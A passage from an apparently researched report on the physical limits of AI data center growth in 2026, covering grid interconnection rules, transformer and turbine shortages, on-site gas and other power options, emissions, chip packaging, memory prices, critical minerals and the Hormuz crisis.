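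The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, moved faster. In January 2026 FERC approved its special study process for large users, which takes about 90 days and requires a $100,000 deposit and a nonrefundable $10,000 fee. FERC also approved a quick process for power plants that serve a new data center no more than two substations away. In June it let SPP offer interruptible service for up to seven years, so that a data center can run while it waits for firm supply.

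On June 18, 2026, FERC told grid operators to adopt comparable rules or explain why they didn't need them. In its order to PJM, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules are unjust and unreasonable because they lack a clear process for studying a large user's request. It suggested treating new customers of 50 megawatts or more as a separate class, finishing studies of their requests within 60 to 90 days, and making them disclose duplicate requests. Studies would also have to consider equipment that gets more out of existing lines, such as better conductors and devices that steer power away from full lines. Trade groups for these technologies say the equipment can often add capacity within one to three years.

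Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FERC chose separate orders over one national rule, partly to limit litigation. This also means that rules will differ from place to place. PJM had 60 days to answer and could ask for 90 more, which would extend the deadline to mid-November, and FERC wants existing deals left alone. The orders can therefore have had almost no effect on data centers due in 2026. Their effect on later ones may also be modest, since a 90-day study saves months but construction takes years.

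### Transformers and switchgear

Even with a signed agreement, a data center cannot connect until its equipment arrives, mainly transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that protect circuits and isolate faults). Kennedy (2026), in *Power Is the First AI Policy*, says transformer lead times have risen from 24–30 months to four or five years, but gives no source. Knuhtsen and colleagues give a more mixed picture. Most critical equipment takes over a year to arrive, and waits have stabilized somewhat since 2025, but GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold three to four years of output on their main product lines. The insulated fittings on a very large transformer's voltage-adjusting device can delay the whole unit, because manufacturers quote three to five years for them. Kennedy's figure of four or five years is therefore plausible for the biggest transformers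 but too high for most of the equipment a data center buys.

Factories can't quickly produce more, so suppliers ration what they have by asking for money up front. The largest technology companies now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Smaller developers often can't afford to reserve equipment that early, and if one of them cancels an order, the next buyer takes the slot. Some American companies have turned to Chinese manufacturers, which relieves the shortage but adds a political risk. New factories take two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028, so supply should improve around then unless demand has grown just as fast.

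### Water

Many data centers get rid of heat by evaporating water, using about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. A site drawing 100 megawatts and cooled entirely this way would evaporate about 3.6 million litres a day, roughly what 12,000 Americans use at home. It would also need some extra water to flush out the minerals left behind. A one-gigawatt site would evaporate 36 million litres a day, a serious burden on a small town's supply in a dry summer. Operators can use sealed loops and large fans, which consume hardly any water but need more electricity, especially on the hot afternoons when the grid has the least spare capacity.

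Treated wastewater is another option. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft spent $31 million on a plant that lets data centers reuse water, and now leases it to the city for $10 a year, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The plant cost a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of dollars needed for a gigawatt campus. Water can rule out a particular site or lead neighbors to oppose it, but it is unlikely to limit AI nationally.

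### Local consent

Voters have become much more hostile to data centers. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that they rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. In a survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. Electricity bills are a major reason. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for a moratorium, or temporary freeze on new permits, and at least four Indiana counties had enacted one. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it.

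Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that local opposition has barely affected construction. The Indiana counties had no data centers, and developers planned less than five megawatts in all of Maine. Most projects that opponents have defeated had no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Experienced developers tend to withdraw before a vote they expect to lose and look for a county more likely to approve the project.

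Knuhtsen and colleagues' own best counterexample is a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle as part of the Stargate project. It was to start operating in late 2026, powered by its own gas plants. State regulators received about 7,155 comments on the air permits and ordered a public hearing. Oracle switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. In May, FERC opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

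Their argument also dates from June, before the November votes, and concerns capacity due in 2026 at sites that already had permits. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so refusals in 2026 will mostly reduce what opens around 2030. How much they reduce it depends on whether developers keep finding places that will accept them. Federal reform can't settle that, because FERC's order leaves decisions about where to build with the states.

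### How much of 2026's capacity is late

Sightline Climate (2026), a market research firm, concluded that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to open before the end of the year. It found at least 16 GW planned for the year, in about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and building typically takes 12 to 18 months. News reports in spring 2026 used Sightline's figure to say that half of the year's planned data centers faced delay or cancellation, but Sightline's forecast was of delay. Cancellations are much rarer, and Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted nine.

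Knuhtsen and colleagues reject even the forecast. They say the two largest cloud companies had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, and that Sightline's data lean towards big, publicized projects by newcomers, which are the most likely to be delayed. Their own forecast for capacity that the largest companies build themselves in North America had changed by only about 1% in six months, and their forecast for leased capacity by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, so it has an incentive to criticize Sightline's, but the criticism is reasonable. A project that had not been started by February was never likely to open by December, so its delay is more a sign of an unrealistic announcement than of a problem with the grid.

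Real projects also run late. A developer in New Jersey promised the AI cloud company Nebius its first 50 megawatts in four months. It took ten or eleven, SemiAnalysis estimates from satellite images, because cooling and electrical equipment arrived late and was installed slowly. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late, by Sightline's count.

If Sightline is right, 8 to 11 GW would still open in 2026. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts the 2025 total at nearly 6 GW, a record, so even at the low end of Sightline's forecast, the industry would add about a third more capacity than in 2025.

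## Ways around the grid and what they cost

The industry can set construction records despite a slow grid partly because some data centers no longer wait for a grid connection. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter, argues that power is a weaker limit than it looks. Ostrovsky's point supports this view, since companies that can pay for chips can probably also pay for power. A rough calculation shows that a higher electricity price would matter little to them.

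### What expensive electricity adds to the bill

A year of electricity for a one-gigawatt site (8.76 TWh) costs $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour and $1.05 billion at $120. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) prices a 10 GW project at about $150 billion for racks of chips and $90 billion for buildings. The table below uses a tenth of each figure and assumes that chips last five years and buildings fifteen.

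| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Power at $60/MWh | Power at $120/MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.53 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Chips | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Buildings | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $4.1 billion | $4.7 billion |

Doubling the price of power raises the total cost by about 13%. The true increase is probably smaller, because the table leaves out interest, staff and repairs, and because some sites cost more to build. At Stargate Abilene's cost per gigawatt, the increase would be about 10%.

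According to Rabobank's *Data centers are building a parallel energy system in the US*, the market price of on-site power is $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid power, and power makes up 10 to 15% of a data center's total cost. A company that paid the highest on-site price instead of the lowest grid price would therefore add only 8 to 13% to the data center's total cost.

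Waiting for a cheaper connection costs much more than paying extra for electricity. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that renting out AI computing brings in $10–12 billion per gigawatt each year. The extra $526 million for electricity is less than three weeks of that revenue, while waiting a year would forfeit all of it. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of an on-site power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment and calculates that a leading AI company could earn it back in 20 days. That assumes annual revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt, which looks like a best case. At ordinary rental rates, it would take five or six months.

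The consultancy CRA gives a much lower estimate. Its *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) finds that a large cloud company would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a year sooner. But CRA assumes a construction cost of $12 million per megawatt, plus $1 million a year for new technology. Epoch AI allows the same $12 million for the buildings alone, so CRA's estimate leaves out most of the cost of AI chips. Delay is so expensive because those chips sit idle.

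### Gas turbines and engines on site

Most data centers that generate their own power burn natural gas. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026. But they expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of the year. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, promoted on-site gas early and sells data on it, but its count is based on orders, which are better evidence than announcements.

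xAI set the pattern in Memphis. It rented truck-mounted turbines of 16 megawatts each, which let it skip the manufacturers' waiting lists, and added 34 truck-mounted gas engines. The site now uses grid power and falls back on its own generators at times of peak demand. Developers call this "bridge power," and it has the advantage that the generators can later serve as backup.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait in late 2025 | Main weakness |
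|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted jet engines (30–60 MW) | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | Heavily booked factories |
| Industrial turbines (5–50 MW) | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Heavily booked factories, slower to start |
| Gas piston engines (3–20 MW) | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Hundreds of units to maintain |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | Price, and parts that wear out in 5–6 years |

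The figures in the table come from Pandey and colleagues. A permanently off-grid site also has to buy spare generators. The US grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. To come close to that reliability, a 200-megawatt site might install 286 megawatts of capacity, made up of 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, so that it can keep running if one fails while others are down for maintenance.

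Companies have scaled up off-grid power faster than expected. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no AI data center planning more than 1 GW of it. By September 2026 OpenAI was about to start up a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines and 1.4 GW of computing equipment.

During training, thousands of chips start and pause their calculations together. At xAI's first Memphis site, this made power demand jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Swings like these wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them.

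The turbines also polluted the air. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. For its second site, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

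In most places, a turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250-megawatt plant with good pollution controls would emit about 241 tons if it ran all year. A gigawatt plant would emit almost four times the threshold. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal ozone standards, the threshold is only 25 tons.

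The developers of Oracle's New Mexico campus tried to avoid the review by splitting its power supply into two plants, each with an emissions limit just below the 250-ton threshold. State regulators decided that limits so close to the threshold would be impossible to enforce. The later switch to fuel cells cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%, but the state's Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding in August 2026. The campus also has no gas yet. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first deliveries in spring 2027 and enough for full power in mid-2028.

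### The queue for turbines

Higher bids don't produce more turbines when the factories are full. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that by July GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company has promised to raise output to 24 GW a year, at which rate the 116 GW backlog would take almost five years to clear. New orders have since slowed somewhat, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

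Turbine manufacturers have reasons not to expand faster. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, during a boom the internet bubble helped drive, and orders then collapsed. Between 2017 and 2022 its output fell below 10 GW a year. Pandey and colleagues report that GE Vernova is now hiring and buying machinery but does not plan to enlarge its factories. Blade supply is another obstacle, because the four Western companies that make most turbine blades also supply jet engine makers and are small enough that a collapse in AI demand could ruin them.

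A buyer in a hurry can take over someone else's delivery slot. In one resale that Holbrook and colleagues found, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. Resale helps when the seller is a speculator with no data center to power, but otherwise it only changes who waits.

Piston engines are easier to make, and high demand has drawn in more supply. In about a year, the number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers grew from 12 to 22. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the engines for Shackelford County, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. The objection that factories are sold out is therefore strong for large turbines, at least until 2030, but much weaker for engines.

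The 75 GW on order would supply roughly 65 GW after allowing for spare generators. That is more than the 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI thought US AI might need in 2030. But some of these orders will fail, because a generator also needs a permit, a gas supply, skilled workers, and the same scarce transformers and switchgear that delay grid connections.

Utilities may have less reason to hurry than engine makers. Latitude Media's *Needing both power and revenue data center construction faces hesitation* reports an argument that electricity rates have not risen to reflect what AI companies would pay, so power suppliers build too little. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose sharply in early 2026, which should strengthen the incentive to build there.

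### Fuel cells, solar and nuclear

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of a flame, so it emits carbon dioxide but very little other pollution. Permits can come quickly. One proposed 560-megawatt plant in Texas was authorized in under a month for a $900 fee. Rabobank puts fuel cell deployment at 90 days, compared with three to seven years for the largest turbines.

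Bloom Energy has nearly all the fuel cell orders, and at the end of 2025 it was aiming to reach 2 GW of yearly production by the end of 2026. The largest fuel cell plants then in operation produced only tens of MW. Fuel cells also need other equipment to handle sudden changes in demand. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the New Mexico campus would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored electricity quickly. The largest existing supercapacitor installation has a capacity of 58 MW.

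Solar panels need neither an air permit for combustion nor a gas pipeline. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) describes an off-grid design that gets about 90% of its power from solar and 10% from gas, a mix that keeps battery costs reasonable. Solar farms average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a one-gigawatt site of this kind would need around 3.6 GW of panels, plus enough batteries to get through most nights.

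The closest working example is a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, which the developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Those batteries could run a one-gigawatt site for less than four minutes. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which would mean about 70 hours of outages a year. Training can tolerate such outages better than a service with paying customers can.

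Nuclear plants produce steady power with no carbon emissions, but Pandey and colleagues expect them to supply almost no additional electricity to data centers before about 2029. Restarting a closed reactor is the quickest option, but only a handful of closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The country's two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about a decade to build. A data center can also connect directly to a nuclear plant that is already running, but this takes power away from the plant's existing customers.

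### Data centers in orbit

Google and SpaceX, among others, have proposed putting AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost constant and projects don't have to satisfy neighbors or grid operators. Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at 50°C sheds about one kilowatt per square metre, counting both faces, so one gigawatt of chips and equipment would need about a square kilometre of radiators.

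Electricity is a small share of the cost of computing, which weakens the case for computing in orbit. Free power would save a one-gigawatt site $526 million to $1.05 billion a year at the prices used above, or $2.6 to $5.3 billion over the five-year life of its chips. Those savings would cover launch costs only below about $130 to $260 per kilogram, assuming the whole system weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt (about twice the weight of the server racks alone) and the satellites cost no more than buildings on the ground. Commercial launches in the mid-2020s cost well over $1,000 per kilogram. Broken chips would also be hard to replace. Orbit makes more sense as a response to long delays on the ground than as a source of cheap electricity, and computing there would have to grow very large before it relieved those delays.

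### Using the grid's idle hours

Because utilities build the grid for its few busiest hours, a data center that cuts its power use in those hours could connect without new power plants. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, estimated how much new demand could fit this way. They used hourly data for 2016 to 2024 from 22 grid regions that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. To each region they added a constant new load, and assumed that it would be cut whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the highest summer or winter peak in the data. They then increased the load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly use:

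share cut = energy withheld ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

At a share of 0.25%, the country could add 76 GW. At 1% it could add 126 GW.

For a one-gigawatt site running at full power, 0.25% of yearly electricity use is about 22 gigawatt-hours. The cuts would fall in an average of 85 hours a year, so a typical cut would take about a quarter of the site's power. Each would last 1.7 hours on average. If the site did less computing during the cuts, it would lose $25–30 million of its $10–12 billion in yearly rental revenue. Connecting to the grid even a month earlier would bring in far more than that.

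A data center operator can cut its draw from the grid by pausing training, moving work to another region or switching to batteries, which typically last two to four hours. The grid operator must also be able to rely on the cut as it would on a power plant, which is harder to achieve.

Cryptocurrency miners have shown that large cuts in electricity demand are possible. One company in Texas reduced its demand by as much as 95% during peaks, and in one month it earned more from this than from Bitcoin. But a miner can switch off without interrupting service to customers. The Nicholas Institute at Duke reports that Google has agreed with two utilities to shift or reduce its data centers' demand when the grid is under stress, though the agreements alone don't show how reliably it can do so. Some companies are also accepting less protection against outages. Microsoft's Atlanta site, for example,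 has no on-site generators or battery backup for its GPUs.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, Varun Sivaram wrote that the Duke findings meant roughly 100 GW could connect with no new power plants or lines. Sivaram runs a company that sells software for making data centers flexible. His claim goes beyond the study because Norris and colleagues did not model transmission lines. They warn that new data centers could overload local lines even when the region as a whole has power to spare.

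The country can also use this spare capacity only once. In PJM, the study found room for 13 GW at a 0.25% cut and 24 GW at a 1% cut, but PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak demand by 2030. Flexibility could cover much of several years' growth there, giving utilities time to build, but PJM would still need new plants.

### Training one model at several sites

Several small grid connections are often easier to get than one very large one. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run that would use 23 data centers across the eastern United States, each beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic network would link the data centers.

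At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the computers calculate how to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. In Epoch AI's design, every site holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then exchange and combine their adjustments so that all the copies stay identical.

The exchange would make training at most 5% longer, even if the chips sat idle during it. The design assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion. That requires about 1.8 million steps, so a 100-day run has 4.8 seconds for each one. At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of adjustments is about 1,150 trillion bits. Links that carry 6,000 trillion bits a second would send it in about 0.19 seconds, and the distance would add roughly 0.02 seconds.

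Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 0.2% of the $240 billion for chips and buildings. On a smaller scale, Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

The power supply is the weaker part of the plan. One of the plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs when local demand peaks. The plant has no spare capacity at those times, so a data center beside it would have to use less power or rely on another source. Multi-site training therefore draws on much of the same unused capacity described in the Duke study, and forecasters shouldn't add the two together. Using multiple sites also adds points of failure and requires permits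 in many places. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites until they need more than about 10 GW.

### Emissions

A gas plant that produces one gigawatt all year emits about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if it is very efficient, and around 5 million if it uses simple turbines. If the on-site equipment now on order supplied 65 GW around the clock, it would emit roughly 200 to 325 million tonnes a year, or 4 to 7% of current US energy emissions. Companies in a hurry often choose less efficient machines because they can get them sooner. Ostrovsky estimates that data centers got about 65% of their electricity from nonrenewable sources in 2026, up from 60% in 2020 and above the US grid's 57%.

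The net increase would be smaller than those totals, because connecting the same data centers to the grid would also raise emissions. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that if demand is high, existing gas and coal plants will run more in 2030 because developers can't build enough new ones in time. By 2035, solar and wind provide most of the new capacity if market conditions favor them, while cheap gas and expensive clean power lead to more gas plants and higher emissions. On-site generators add to the risk of higher emissions, because a company that has already paid for a gas plant may keep running it after the grid connection arrives.

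## Chip factories, memory and the rare materials they depend on

A company with enough electricity still needs chips, and very few factories can make them. An AI accelerator (a GPU or another chip built for AI) needs processors cut from an advanced wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging to join them. Each of the three has its own limit on output.

### Packaging and wafers

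The main packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate." TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon, whose fine wiring carries data between them. It then mounts the slab on a base that connects to the circuit board. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. The memory has to arrive in time for packaging, so a memory shortage leaves finished processors unpackaged.

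In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they already had nearly all the packaging and HBM, so making more AI chips required more packaging and memory factories.

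Packaging has expanded quickly. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. TrendForce (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026, plus 50,000 to 60,000 at partner companies. Investors quoted in the same article expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% in June to 10% by the end of the year.

Wafer supply is harder to expand. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on the company's October earnings call. AI has grown much faster by taking a larger share of the wafers, which can't continue for long. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year, roughly as packaging capacity has, while the total supply grew by 7%, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 78% in 2028. In 2029, AI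 would need more than the total supply. If supply grew by 20% a year instead, AI would still need about 93% of it in 2029.

TSMC is therefore building more. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, the company raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Three months earlier, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the top of the range had been $56 billion. It is also converting older production lines to its 3-nanometer process, one of the generations that AI chips use. (A smaller number means a newer process.)

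Developing a new chipmaking process, building the factories and reaching high output takes five to seven years, and "there are no shortcuts," TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors. Adding a factory for an existing process is faster. In October TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometer plant in Tainan, Taiwan, that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. A Chinese transcript of that call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) also gives expected start dates for three 3-nanometer plants already on the way: the first half of 2027 for one in Tainan, the third quarter of 2027 for one in Arizona and 2028 for one in Japan. All of these plants are due too late to help a company that needs more chips in early 2027.

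Even these dates depend on other suppliers. In July TSMC expected no bottleneck in its expansion, but by October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so TSMC can't buy more of them from a rival.

### Memory

HBM consists of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, control nearly 80% of the market, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). The American company Micron has most of the rest. All three also make ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so when they shift production to HBM, they make less memory overall.

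The shortage has spread to ordinary memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports figures from Counterpoint, a market research firm, that put world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4%. The contract price of one standard chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Factories are clearly running near their limit if a more than fivefold price rise brings so little extra supply. Phone and PC makers lost out, and their shipments fell by about 20%.

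HBM itself got cheaper for a while. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports that its average price in the second quarter of 2026 was lower than a year before, because an older version lost value and the launch of the new one, HBM4, ran late. Meanwhile, AI agents increased demand for ordinary memory, since much of their work runs on general-purpose processors. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter but fell as a share of all DRAM revenue.

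This probably won't last, because memory makers have less reason to produce HBM when ordinary DRAM is so profitable. Industry sources cited in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) say HBM prices could more than double that year. Counterpoint expects HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, the 288 gigabytes of memory on NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator would cost about $9,200.

Samsung expects the memory shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). The company is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. Such contracts typically last three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). They should make manufacturers more willing to build factories, because buyers have promised to take the output even if the AI boom fades. Until those factories open, buyers without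 a contract have to compete for the remaining supply.

### Minor metals and gases

Chipmaking and data centers also depend on small amounts of unusual materials. The table gives approximate figures for 2024 except where marked. China's shares for gallium, rare earths and tungsten are more recent and come from Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* of how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is.

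| Material and use | World output a year | Leading producer | By-product of | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium: power converters, lasers for optical links | 760 tonnes | China, 99% | Aluminum refining | Silicon or silicon carbide in converters |
| Germanium: optical fiber, fast communication chips | Roughly 200 tonnes | China, about 60% | Zinc refining, coal ash | Silicon in some circuits |
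| Rare earths: wafer polishing, linings for etching machines, magnets | 390,000 tonnes | China, 69% of mining and 90% of processing | Partly iron ore | Usually less effective |
| Tungsten: tiny contacts between transistors and wiring | 81,000 tonnes | China, 79% | Mostly none | Molybdenum in some newer chips |
| High-purity quartz: crucibles for melting silicon | No reliable total | United States, 70–90% of the purest grade | None | Synthetic silica, at a higher cost |
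| Neon: lasers that print chip patterns | 540 tonnes used by chipmakers (2021) | Ukraine, about half of chip-grade supply before 2022 | Oxygen production for steelmaking | None in these lasers, but factories can recycle it |
| Helium: cooling wafers | 180 million cubic metres | United States and Qatar, about a third each | Natural gas | None at scale, but factories can recycle it |

The supply of a by-product responds weakly to its own price. Gallium occurs in tiny amounts in aluminum ore, and refineries decide how much ore to process based on the price of aluminum. Even a tenfold rise in the gallium price would not lead them to process much more. It could lead refineries that now discard their gallium to install equipment to recover it, but that takes years. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, so a shutdown at a gas plant in Qatar also halts the plant's helium production, however much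 chipmakers would pay.

China's dominance comes more from its factories than from its mineral deposits. Akimitsu measures concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the squares, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. Gallium production scores 9,804, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Rare earths score 5,054 for mining but 8,100 for processing, and Akimitsu finds that reserves are the least concentrated of all. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, but not quickly enough to help a chipmaker during a sudden ban.

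Akimitsu also explains why a price rise does little harm. If a material makes up 0.01% of a product's cost and its price rises tenfold, the product costs only 0.09% more. But if a factory loses the material altogether and can't replace it, it can't make the product at any price. Nobody has cut off the supply of memory, but memory is expensive enough that higher prices matter too.

Two earlier scares show how chipmakers cope with a temporary loss of supply. Russia's 2022 invasion shut Ukraine's main neon purifiers, and neon prices rose many times over. Chipmakers kept producing by using their stocks, recycling more gas and buying from China. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, the main source of the purest quartz, but they began to reopen within a few weeks.

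### China's export controls

China has deliberately restricted exports of gallium and germanium. From August 2023, exporters needed a license, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month. Shipments resumed as officials granted licenses, but almost none went to the United States in 2024. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its own chip export rules, China banned sales of both metals to the United States.

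China imposed further export controls in 2025. In February it began to require licenses for tungsten, indium, molybdenum, tellurium and bismuth. In April it added seven rare earths, including yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines. In October it announced its widest measures yet, covering more rare earths and some foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths. Exports for use in advanced chips would need case-by-case approval.

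China suspended the October measures until November 10, 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October. It soon also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States, until November 27, 2026. The earlier licensing rules stayed in place throughout. The suspensions gave buyers a year to build up stocks but did little to reduce their dependence on China. In August 2026, Akimitsu still put China's share of gallium production at 99%.

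Outside China, the price of germanium rose from a little over $1,000 per kilogram at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 in September 2025, and the price of gallium more than doubled between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Van de Graaf expects data centers to account for more than a tenth of gallium demand by 2030, which would leave AI companies more exposed to its price, though they can afford to outbid most other users.

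There is no sign that AI chip output fell. TSMC's packaging capacity more than quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and sales of AI computing power kept growing fast. Chipmakers had stocks, needed little of each metal and could often buy through other countries. The controls never fully cut off their supply. The controls did more harm to carmakers. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week in May 2025 because it could not get enough rare earth magnets.

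### The Hormuz crisis

The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz was a harder test because it affected both materials and energy. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) warned in March that the war could soon disrupt East Asia's chip industry. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30 to 40% of their electricity from natural gas, which they import as liquefied natural gas (LNG). South Korea bought about 20% of its LNG and 70% of its oil from the Middle East in 2025, and its main share index fell almost 20% when the war broke out.

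Attacks in March on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas-processing hub, made the disruption worse. They destroyed nearly a fifth of the country's LNG export capacity, according to the newsletter The Peak. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* noted that Qatar makes its helium as a by-product of natural gas, so the damage cut the supply of both. Manara Magazine (2026) reports that helium prices doubled and that supplies of bromine and sulfuric acid, which chipmakers also need, were disrupted.

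Chipmakers had several ways to get through the helium shortage. They use 24% of the world's helium, according to one estimate cited by Epoch AI. Without the Gulf's third of world supply, there would still be almost three times as much helium as chipmakers use, though they would have to outbid other buyers and move the gas to Asia. South Korea reported enough helium to last through June, and its memory makers sought more from the United States. Axios reported that Moody's also pointed to stored helium, long-term contracts and recycling as buffers.

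Gas for electricity was the more serious risk, because Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply of LNG. TSMC used 25 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 8% of the island's consumption and an average of almost 3 GW. Electricity is a small part of TSMC's costs, so Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories, but a physical shortage could still have stopped them. In April TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG through at least May, and that the company expected no near-term disruption.

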